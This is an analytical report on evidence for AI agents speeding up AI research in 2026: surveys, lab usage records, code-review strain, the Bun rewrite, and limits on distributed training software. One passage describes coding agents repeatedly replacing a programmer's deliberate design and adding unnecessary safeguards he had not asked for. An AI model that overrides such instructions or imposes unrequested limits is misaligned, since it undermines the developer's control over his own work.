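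A large uplift on chosen tasks is also weak evidence of a large uplift on the whole job. METR (2026) analysed records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026, and estimated that they did the tasks in those sessions about 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The METR analyst treats this as a soft upper limit on their real uplift, which was probably much lower. People give agents the tasks that agents do best, and the rest of the job may hardly change. Suppose an agent makes a researcher ten times as fast at tasks that used to take ten hours of a 40-hour week. Those tasks now take one hour, so the same week's work takes 31 hours, an uplift of only 1.29x on the whole job.

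Survey respondents may also be unusual. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had stronger opinions about AI than the rest. METR also looked closely at seven people who had answered 10x or more at least twice when asked about value. It could see the results of two people's work, and it was confident that both had exaggerated. One person appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this showed greater speed or quantity more than greater value.

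METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected their answers. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work, so their lower answers don't justify dividing everyone's answers by a fixed amount. The surveys are good evidence that technical workers find AI useful and think it became more useful between 2025 and 2026, but much weaker evidence of the exact size of the gain.

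### How much work the labs hand to agents

AI companies also keep records of what their agents do, and these records do not depend on anyone's memory. They show how much work people delegate to AI, but they do not directly measure how much faster the company works.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is an early attempt to measure this across a whole company. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it rates AI research and development work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without people). At AL3, AI "collaborates" and may do large parts of a task, but a person directs it closely. At AL4, AI "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. If an engineer tells Claude which files to change and checks each step, Claude is collaborating. If the engineer asks Claude why a training job keeps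 crashing, and it finds and fixes the problem, Claude is probably leading.

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It collaborated on or led more than 90%. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports. At that level, called AL5, an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution without people.

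A rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is large, but it is difficult to translate into uplift. If the 26% were a share of the hours people would otherwise have worked, and AI-led tasks now took them no time, they would need 74 hours for what used to take 100, an uplift of 1.35x. In practice, supervising the AI takes time, while collaborating with it on other tasks saves some, so the real uplift could be lower or higher. Anthropic also built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which may miss work that people did by thinking or talking to colleagues.

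In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. This is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI that often needed correction could meet this definition, because it does not require the system to succeed every time or to work alone.

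OpenAI gives some evidence of how often people step in. It used an AI agent to classify tasks by difficulty and outcome, excluding tasks whose outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. That figure leaves out failures, so agents completed fewer than half of all classified tasks of this length on their own. If 60% of these tasks had succeeded, for example, agents would have finished fewer than 30% without help.

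Anthropic reports a higher figure for a different measure. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The companies sort tasks and define help differently, so the gap between their figures does not show whose agents are better.

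Agent use at OpenAI has grown greatly. By mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000. Until June, agents' total running time had been less than the staff's total working time. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's computing power also grew a lot over that period, so agents may not account for all of the increase in experiments.

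Some of the better evidence comes from how often OpenAI's researchers ask colleagues for help. They now post fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help. Attendance has fallen at several teams' regular sessions for helping researchers fix their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. As far as OpenAI knows, the requests have not moved to another channel with human helpers. This suggests that agents have taken over some work that colleagues used to do, but it doesn't show how many times faster research has become. OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures for activity.

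### Human attention and the newest figures

An internal study that Anthropic published in October 2026 shows why agent activity can grow much faster than useful work. In March, agents' combined working hours passed those of staff for the first time. By August, the agents that employees directed themselves were working six times as many hours as those employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. But agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for instructions, feedback or approval from people. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

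The Russian-language article *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could have taken more than half the working week. The study's hours count computing and tool use, whether or not the result was valuable. The study also lacked a comparison group, and Anthropic was growing quickly and reorganising its teams as agents spread. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, code volume per engineer has risen to more than 45 times its 2024 level, but none of these surveys reports a median uplift of that size.

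The highest self-reports come from informal Slack polls in October 2026, in which some Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* describes a METR report on Anthropic that mentions these polls. METR's own estimate is of the company's progress rather than its employees' speed. Using Anthropic's internal index of test results, METR calculated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to using AI in research and development, though it considered that share very uncertain.

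Both figures can be true, since people may work much faster while the company still waits for experiments and training runs. Under Greenblatt's rough rule of thumb, researchers would have to work about three times as fast for progress to be 1.9 times as fast with the same compute. That is closer to the medians in the spring surveys than to 12x, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

METR had unusually good access for this report, including interviews and results from unreleased models. Readers can see much less of the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate how much the models have improved.

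| Measure | Population | Date | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial (Becker and colleagues) | 16 experienced open-source developers, 246 tasks | February to June 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer with AI | Old tools, and projects the developers knew very well |
| Follow-up trial (METR) | 57 open-source developers, more than 800 tasks | From August 2025 | 18% less time for original developers, 4% less for new ones | People kept out tasks that suited AI, or refused to join |
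| Analysis of coding sessions (METR) | 7 METR technical staff | January 2026 | About 1.5x to 13x on tasks done with Claude Code | Leaves out the rest of the job |
| Survey (METR) | 349 technical workers | February to April 2026 | Median 1.4x to 2x for value, 3x for speed | Self-reports, with about 2% of people emailed responding |
| Staff poll (Anthropic) | 130 Anthropic research staff | March 2026 | Median of about 4x as much output | Self-reports, which Anthropic expects to be somewhat high |
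| R&D Automation Index (Mint) | Anthropic's AI research and development | February to August 2026 | Share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% | Measures delegation, and relies on internal records such as Slack messages |
| Agent records (OpenAI) | OpenAI's research organisation | January to August 2026 | Over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help | An AI classifier judged the tasks, and unclear outcomes do not count |
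| Pace of model improvement (METR, reported by Diario Popular) | Anthropic's models | October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.9x as fast, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI use | Anthropic removed much of the evidence, and the index favours tasks that are easy to check |

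## Why might more code help products more than infrastructure?

People at AI companies say they work several times faster with agents, but their models have not improved several times faster. This may be partly because more code helps products more than infrastructure, the software that trains, tests and serves models and runs computing clusters. An extra app feature can be useful by itself, but extra code in a training system may not improve the next model and could even delay it.

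### How much code AI writes

Anthropic could trace to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code that reached its production codebase in May 2026. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is cautious because the tracing has gaps and automatic generators produced some of the remaining lines. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements from Google and OpenAI that AI writes 75% or more of their new code too.

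Even if AI writes a high share of code, it may not have replaced much human writing, because the total amount of code has grown too. Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in merged code, so an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would merge 800 now. If Claude writes 80% of them, the other 160 are still more than the engineer's whole output before. Claude's share could be entirely extra code. Some engineers have stopped typing code, but the share alone isn't enough to tell how many.

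Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The company does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, so they have little reason to pad their code, though agents may still write more than a task needs.

*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a study of more than 30 million commits, which are saved sets of related code changes. Earlier AI tools wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States but increased programmers' output by an estimated 3.6% only. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the 3.6% is out of date.

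### Twenty app features and one training change

Suppose an agent writes 20 small features for a chatbot app, such as an export button and a search box. Each works without the others. A tester can try one in a few minutes, and the company can give it to 1% of users first and switch it off if it causes trouble. If five of the features are useless, the company still has 15. Forty features would probably be worth less than twice as much as 20, because teams tend to build their best ideas first, but each extra feature can still add something.

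Another agent changes 40 lines of code that control how chips exchange gradients. In training, each chip calculates from different examples how the model's parameters should change. These changes are its gradient, and the chips have to combine their gradients before the next step. The new code makes the exchange faster and shortens a 90-day training run by nine days. The agent could write 20 versions of this change overnight, but the run can use only one.

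A mistake in the new code might not show up on the eight chips where engineers first try it. Suppose the team notices on day 30 that the model is learning badly and has to start again with the old code, losing 30 days. With these invented numbers, the change is worth making only if the chance of such a fault is below about 23%. At that point, the expected saving (77% of nine days) equals the expected loss (23% of 30 days). Better testing affects this calculation far more than writing the 40 lines faster does. Hugging Face had a real loss of this kind when it restarted SmolLM3's training after one trillion tokens.

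Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws in research code can end up in the trained model, where they may be impossible to detect and where fixing them means training again. Extra code also has to be maintained, so an engineer may help more by removing 1,000 unnecessary lines than by adding 1,000 new ones. Many teams depend on the same training code, and when a run fails, someone has to work out which part caused the failure.

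Product code also affects the next model less directly than infrastructure code does. A better app can bring in money for chips, but a faster gradient exchange shortens the training run.

### From lines of code to finished software

The evidence so far shows smaller gains for product software than the argument would predict if more code reliably made better products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone.

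| What the developers produced | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5x |
| Separate projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3x |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. This is close to the elasticity of zero implied by Amdahl's law, so extra code can replace very little of the human work.

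A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. If code and human effort start at 1 and have equal weight, the formula for one stage is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. If that 26% gain goes through a second stage with the same weights and no extra human effort, it shrinks to about 10%. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, and more weight on code would give larger gains.

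Releases are an imperfect measure of finished work, because a team that put three times as many features into each monthly release would show no increase. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four places where people download software, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, though the increase varied a lot between stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them, and the data cannot show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of the code that trains frontier models.

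*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company, which sells software to other businesses. The data run from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double, within 12 months, the number of pull requests they merged. The company put no limits on their use of AI tools.

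The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase would probably have happened without AI, so He et al. compared developers who had started using AI with their colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as the developer used it more. The size of the later gain is uncertain because productive developers also tend to use AI more.

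The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old bugs or new ones introduced by AI. They also note that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

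Their comparison of old and new code comes closest to testing the infrastructure argument. In repositories (separate stores of code) that the company had created since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44%. In older repositories, the estimate was 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The older code includes a large core that engineers began in 2012. This core resembles infrastructure if many other parts of the product depend on it, but He and colleagues sorted code by age, not purpose. The newer repositories also used more modern technology. The result supports the argument only indirectly, because training code for a frontier model can be both recent and hard to change safely.

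### When people can't review it all

Someone other than the author usually reviews a code change before it joins a shared codebase. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The company gave much of the work to AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

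Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a reviewer comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Humans approved about half of pull requests without comment, both before and after the change. After their first human review, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and in the weeks after merging AI-written code, they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is encouraging for companies that want to automate review, but these measures can miss security holes and code that becomes harder to maintain. A company may be able to accept that risk in an app and repair faults later, whereas a late repair in a long training run can waste weeks of computation on thousands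 of chips.

Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and to review Claude's code instead. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by May 2026, though some disagree. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. The company also has a bottleneck outside engineering, because employees with capable models now come up with far more ideas, projects and tools than it can pursue. Faster review alone would not solve this, since people would still have to decide which ones deserve attention.

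Open-source projects show a similar strain. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people write with AI close without explicit review. People who did not own the code they were changing got approval faster and with less scrutiny than a project's core members did. Bodkin and colleagues studied leading open-source AI projects, whose code is closer to what frontier companies write. They found that as the volume of code grew, reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer on changes from automated accounts. Comments per line can fall simply because there is more code, so the figures alone do not prove that reviewers missed more faults.

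Some researchers at frontier companies say openly that they hardly read the code anymore. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose audits of understanding, in which an independent auditor would pick an important piece of work, such as a change to a training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they could not, they would have to stop developing it until they could. The audits would deliberately slow some work to improve the chance of finding faults before they reached a model.

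### Fixes and translations that worked

Agents have also done a lot of useful backend work. The clearest example is the 800 fixes that made one class of Anthropic's API errors a thousand times rarer. Other programs use a model through its API, so the fixes were to the software that serves models. Fixing other people's bugs is slow for engineers because they have to keep a lot of unfamiliar code in mind. The additional code made an existing system more reliable, and the company could check the result by counting errors.

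A larger example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and that Claude Code relies on. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes using Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. Translating the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days, and Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an Anthropic model that was not yet public, so he has an interest in its success.

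Sumner wanted to use Rust because many of Bun's crashes came from mistakes in handling memory, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. The agents soon began to interfere with one another's unsaved work, so he banned the commands that caused it. He then divided the job among four groups of 16 agents. At their fastest, the agents together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

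Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the code, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the compiler accepted new code that released memory while another library was still using it, but a reviewer caught the bug.

Writing the code was a small part of rewriting Bun in Rust. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished a first version in about two days, but none of it compiled. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors. Most of the remaining time went into making Bun's commands work, passing its tests and cleaning up the code.

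Bun's tests made the project possible because its developers had written them in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and the Rust versions. The aim was to keep Bun's behaviour the same, and the tests contain about a million separate checks of that behaviour. An engineer who invents a new way to train a model usually has no finished version to compare it with.

Liu (2026), a software developer, objects that passing the tests shows only that Bun works correctly in the situations they cover. Tests may miss faults that appear under heavy load, when several operations happen at once, or when the program must recover from an error. Liu also points out that Claude both wrote and reviewed the code, and that no person has read all of it. These gaps are serious for software that millions of people download, and they would matter for training code too.

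The Bun team has added more checks since merging the new code. An excerpt from *Rewriting Bun in Rust* on the forum Tildes mentions 11 rounds of AI security review and continuous fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail). As of July 19, 2026, version 1.4.0 had not been officially released outside Bun's early test channel, according to Willison (2026). The project is strong evidence that agents can quickly translate a large, well-tested program, but the new code's long-term reliability will take longer to judge.

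Bun is one of several such migrations. Anthropic reports in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* that its developers, working individually, migrated ten packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines within a month. All of these migrations started from working code, which gave the agents something to match.

### Does ease of checking matter more?

Bun and the API fixes suggest that how easily people can check code may matter more than whether it belongs to a product. Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and co-founder of OpenAI, encountered both easy and difficult cases while building nanochat, which he released in October 2025. Its roughly 8,000 lines of code take a small chatbot through every stage of training. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents had been "not net useful" for most of the project.

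Karpathy had written his own code for combining gradients from eight chips, and the agents kept trying to replace it with a standard tool that he had left out on purpose. They also added unnecessary safeguards and used outdated functions. But AI helped him rewrite the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, in Rust. He already had a Python version that he fully understood, and tests to compare the two.

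Both jobs were infrastructure work, so the difference between product and infrastructure cannot explain the results. One possible explanation is how easy the work was to check. Another is that the models had seen plenty of Rust code in training but little that resembled Karpathy's unusual design. He thought agents were poor at writing code that nobody had written before, and he saw this as a reason to expect slower AI progress.

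By March 2026, Karpathy had not written a line of code himself in months, according to Ma (2026) in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*. Dubach writes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy places the turning point in December 2025 and had found agents only "kind of helpful" before then. His criticisms from October are therefore poor evidence of what agents can do now. But his new habits do not show that agents can design an unfamiliar training system without close direction, since he may still decide how the code should work.

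Researchers were adopting agents at different speeds in early 2026. In Fridman's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, Nathan Lambert said he used Claude Opus 4.5 for code. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books about building language models, preferred a more limited assistant because he liked to see what was happening in his projects. That preference reflects taste as well as evidence, and it makes sense for someone who wants to know exactly what an experiment tested.

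"Easy to check" can mean that it is easy to tell whether a change works or whether it helps. A tester can see within minutes whether a new export button works, but a company may need months to learn whether it makes people use the app more. If engineers speed up gradient exchange, they can measure the time saved almost at once, but they may need weeks to be sure that the model still learns properly. The table gives examples of how the two checks can differ.

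| Example | Does it work correctly? | Is it worth having? |
|---|---|---|
| New feature in an app | Usually quick to check | Slow, because it depends on what users do |
| Fix for a common API error | Quick, because the errors become rarer | Quick, for the same reason |
| Translation of a well-tested program | Fairly quick, apart from cases the tests miss | Depends on why the team wanted it |
| Faster gradient exchange | Slow, if faults appear only in large runs | Quick, because engineers can time it |

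Ease of checking explains the successes better than the division between product and infrastructure does. It also helps explain why many new apps have not led to more app use, since developers can confirm that an app runs without learning whether anyone wants it. But the division between product and infrastructure still matters, because a small fault in shared training code can do far more damage than one in a single feature.

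The limits on agents can also change, because engineers can ask agents to write simulations of chip failures, or tests that compare a new training method with a slower one they already trust. This extra code could be worth more than the change it tests. However, a simulation covers only the failures that someone thought to include, and a full-size test takes up chips that the company could have used for training.

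## What limits AI tools in building distributed training systems?

Distributed training software coordinates thousands of chips to train one model. It is harder to check than most code because some faults appear only when the whole cluster is running. AI tools also have less room to improve it than they do with small test programs, because engineers have already made it fairly efficient and no software can push a chip past its top speed.

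### How one model runs on thousands of chips

A frontier model is too big for one chip. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At two bytes each, the parameters alone take up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. During training, the chips also have to store gradients and other values for every parameter.

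Meta's software split the work in three ways at once.

| What the software splits | What one chip handles | Number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| The matrices in each layer | An eighth of each large matrix | 8 |
| The layers | About eight of the model's 126 layers | 16 |
| The training text | A share of each batch of text | 128 |

One copy of the model therefore took up 8 × 16 = 128 chips, and 128 copies filled the cluster. When Meta later trained the model on very long texts, the software also split each text across chips.

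In each training step, every copy of the model processes different text. The chips that hold the first layers pass their results to the chips that hold the next layers. Within a layer, eight chips each multiply by their own part of a matrix and then combine their results. After the last layer, the software measures the error and works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradients. Chips that hold the same part of the model in different copies then exchange gradients, so every copy updates its parameters in the same way.

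The eight chips that share a matrix have to combine results many times in each step, so Meta put them in the same server, where connections are fastest. Gradients can travel further because the software can send them while other calculations continue.

Splitting the layers leaves some chips idle. At the start of a step, the chips with the last layers have nothing to do until the first results reach them. To shorten the wait, the software cuts each batch of text into pieces and sends them through one after another. Meta gives a formula for the idle time as a share of computing time:

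idle share = (p − 1) / (v × m)

Here p is the number of groups of chips that share the layers, m is the number of pieces, and v is the number of separate blocks of layers each group holds. With four groups, two blocks each and ten pieces, the idle share is 3/20, or 15%. Cutting the batch into 20 pieces would halve that share, but chips work less efficiently on small pieces. Engineers have to balance many such choices, and Meta wrote programs to predict the speed and memory use of different arrangements.

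### Failures and restarts

In most large runs, all the chips must finish a step before any can start the next. If one chip fails, the whole job may stop, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint of the parameters, the rest of the training state and the run's place in the text. After a failure, every chip restarts from the last checkpoint.

Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3. Of these, 419 were unplanned, or about one every three hours. About 78% of the unplanned interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and 12.9% came from software bugs. A coding agent that removed every software bug would therefore have prevented only about one in eight unplanned interruptions.

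Meta's staff had to do significant manual work only three times in those 54 days, because automatic systems handled the rest. Training still moved forward for more than 90% of the elapsed time. Ordinary automation had therefore taken over most routine repairs before coding agents became capable, so agents can save less labor there.

Larger clusters fail more often. According to *TrainMover* (2024), Meta's jobs on 1,024 chips ran for an average of 7.9 hours before a failure, compared with 2.7 hours for the Llama 3 job on 16,000.

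*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's more recent experience. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, reached 95% to 97% effective training time. For 100,000 GPUs, the paper estimates a failure every 18 minutes and a restart time of 10 minutes, which would leave eight minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. The real figure would be lower because this calculation doesn't count work lost since the last checkpoint.

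Their solution is to divide the cluster into 10 to 20 groups of several thousand chips, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, while the others keep training. The restarted group copies the current parameters from a healthy group while that group works on the next step. At the end of the step, the restarted group contributes a gradient of zero and receives the combined gradient from the others, so it ends up with the same parameters as they do. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the delay after a failure from ten minutes to three. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that effective training time would rise from 44% to 80%, or 1.8 times as much training from the same chips.

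The 1.8x gain depends on the estimate that the cluster would fail every 18 minutes. In the 32,000-chip job, interruptions occurred 2.3 times a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, a 100,000-chip cluster with eight chips per server, as in the Llama 3 cluster, would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, and the old method would already reach about 80%. A new and larger cluster may well be less reliable than an established one, but a 1.8x gain requires very frequent failures.

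### The ceiling on better software

Chip utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum calculating speed that goes into the model's own calculations. During Llama 3's main training stage on 16,384 chips, each chip did about 400 trillion useful operations per second, or 41% of its maximum. Utilisation ranged from 38% to 43% across stages. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, reached 55.2% with a smaller model on 12,288 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

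Better software can speed up a training run by at most a factor of 1 divided by the current utilisation. At 40% utilisation, that limit is 1/0.4 = 2.5. Real software cannot reach it, because chips always spend some time moving data and waiting for one another.

Improving one kernel, a small program that carries out one mathematical operation on a chip, usually saves much less time. Suppose a kernel takes 10% of a run and an agent makes it 25% faster. The kernel then takes 10/1.25 = 8% of the original running time, so the whole run is only 2% shorter. The table applies these calculations to a 90-day run.

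| Change | Speed-up | New length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| One kernel, 10% of the run, becomes 25% faster | 1.02x | 88.2 days |
| Utilisation rises from 40% to 50% | 1.25x | 72 days |
| Utilisation rises from 40% to 60% | 1.5x | 60 days |
| Utilisation rises from 40% to 100% | 2.5x | 36 days |

Failures can raise the maximum gain from better software. Suppose utilisation is 40% while the run is moving forward, but effective training time is only 44%. Less than 18% of the cluster's capacity then does useful work, so perfect software that also eliminated the delays could bring a 5.7-fold gain. At 80% effective training time, the limit is about 3.1-fold.

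The ceiling applies only if the calculation and the chips stay the same. A better training method may need fewer calculations, which is a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Engineers can also use less precise numbers. An H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, but lower precision can make the model worse.

Faster training code also speeds up experiments that use it. In the hypothetical 12-month cycle from earlier, the final run and waiting for experiments each took three months. If both went 2.5 times as fast, the cycle would shrink to 8.4 months, a speed-up of about 1.43x. Instant coding would save only slightly more time.

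### Faults that small tests miss

An agent would need the whole cluster to fully test a change to distributed training. One hour on 100,000 chips uses as much chip time as 11 days on the 384 chips that trained SmolLM3. Salpekar and colleagues write that regular tests at that scale are "not practical" and that smaller tests may miss problems. They ran one experiment with 98,000 chips to measure recovery time, but they used 256 chips and extrapolated to check whether their method harmed the model's quality.

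Some delays grow faster than the number of chips. Meta's communication software took 17 seconds to open all its connections with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000, nearly 12 times as long for about six times as many chips. An AI agent working on a few dozen chips would have little reason to address this delay.

Simulation can reveal some of these problems early. Meta's engineers built a tool that simulates a huge training run on ordinary processors, which are much easier to get. It replaces the calculations on the training chips with simple stand-ins but keeps the surrounding logic. In a simulation of 100,000 chips, the system that decides which groups are healthy took nine seconds to respond. The engineers reduced this to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later showed the same delay. An agent could use a tool like this to try many changes without occupying the cluster. But the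 tool can't find faults in code that runs on the training chips.

A run can also go wrong without stopping. Chips sometimes return incorrect results without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google estimated that this happened every week or two during Gemini's training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In Meta's 32,000-chip job, numerical problems of this general kind caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

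Code can cause similar trouble even when the chips work perfectly. Many training programs use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which keeps only about two or three significant digits. The format cannot represent 257, so 256 + 1 rounds down to 256, and a program that starts at 256 and adds 1 a thousand times still ends up with 256. A program that adds up gradients this way can lose many small contributions without any sign of an error. Meta's engineers found several numerical problems by comparing the loss between different ways of splitting the model, and added up Llama 3's gradients in a more precise 32-bit format.

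An agent may therefore write code that runs, passes its tests and looks faster, but produces a slightly worse model. If the loss later rises, the agent or an engineer must also work out whether the cause is the new code, a faulty chip or the training text. Over three months, ByteDance's monitoring system detected 38,236 failures with an explicit error and 5,948 without one, about one in seven of the total. The company still achieved 97% effective training time on 9,600 chips, so good monitoring can limit the time lost to failures even when their causes are hard to find.

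Many faults also appear too late for inexpensive tests to catch. *L4* (2025), a study of training failures in jobs that used an average of 941 chips, found that 74.1% happened after the repeated training steps had begun, when the chips were already committed to the run.

### Private knowledge

Companies publish little of the code that runs their largest clusters, so AI models have seen few examples of it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *State of AI in 2026*, Lambert said models were "quite bad" at distributed machine learning for this reason, but excellent at websites and traditional machine learning. He expected rapid improvement, and thought that getting several groups of chips to communicate during reinforcement learning would be much easier by the end of 2026, though still hard. Much stronger models have come out since he made these comments early that year.

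An agent inside a company can learn things a public model doesn't know by reading the company's own code, error records and notes from past failures. But the experienced developers in METR's first trial also relied on unwritten knowledge about their projects. If nobody has recorded why a training program avoids a certain setting, an agent may remove that safeguard while tidying up the code.

### AlphaEvolve and KernelEvolve

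AI tools have already improved software that trains frontier models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent of the same name that searches for better algorithms. Gemini models propose programs, and automatic tests run and score them. The agent stores the programs in a database and uses promising ones as starting points for new proposals. After many rounds, this can produce solutions nobody specified in advance.

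AlphaEvolve found a better way to break up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini's training. This made the multiplication's kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, since making 5.3% of a run 23% faster shortens the run by 1%.

In a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, a 1% saving would free about 2.2 million chip-hours, nearly eight times what SmolLM3's main run used, but the model would be ready less than a day earlier. AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments, so Google's engineers could improve more kernels. Each one would bring a small gain, and the utilisation ceiling would still limit the total.

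Google DeepMind's update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that Google now regularly uses the agent to help design its AI chips, and that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. This gain was larger than Gemini's 1% most likely because Klarna's software had more waste to remove. Both results come from the company that makes AlphaEvolve, and such announcements are more likely to include successes than failures.

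Meta has built a similar system, described in *KernelEvolve* (2025). It writes kernels for the models that choose advertisements, and Meta has tested it on chips from Nvidia and AMD as well as its own. An expert might need two to eight weeks to optimise a kernel for one type of chip, but KernelEvolve can do it in hours. Its kernels run up to 17 times as fast as versions in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI.

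Meta's results for individual kernels range from 1.25x to 17x, according to Clark in *Import AI 439*. The 17x gain was on one of Meta's own chips, and several others were for preparing data before it reaches the model. Language-model training depends much more on large matrix multiplications, for which highly optimised software already exists. KernelEvolve is therefore weak evidence that AI could greatly speed up a frontier training run.

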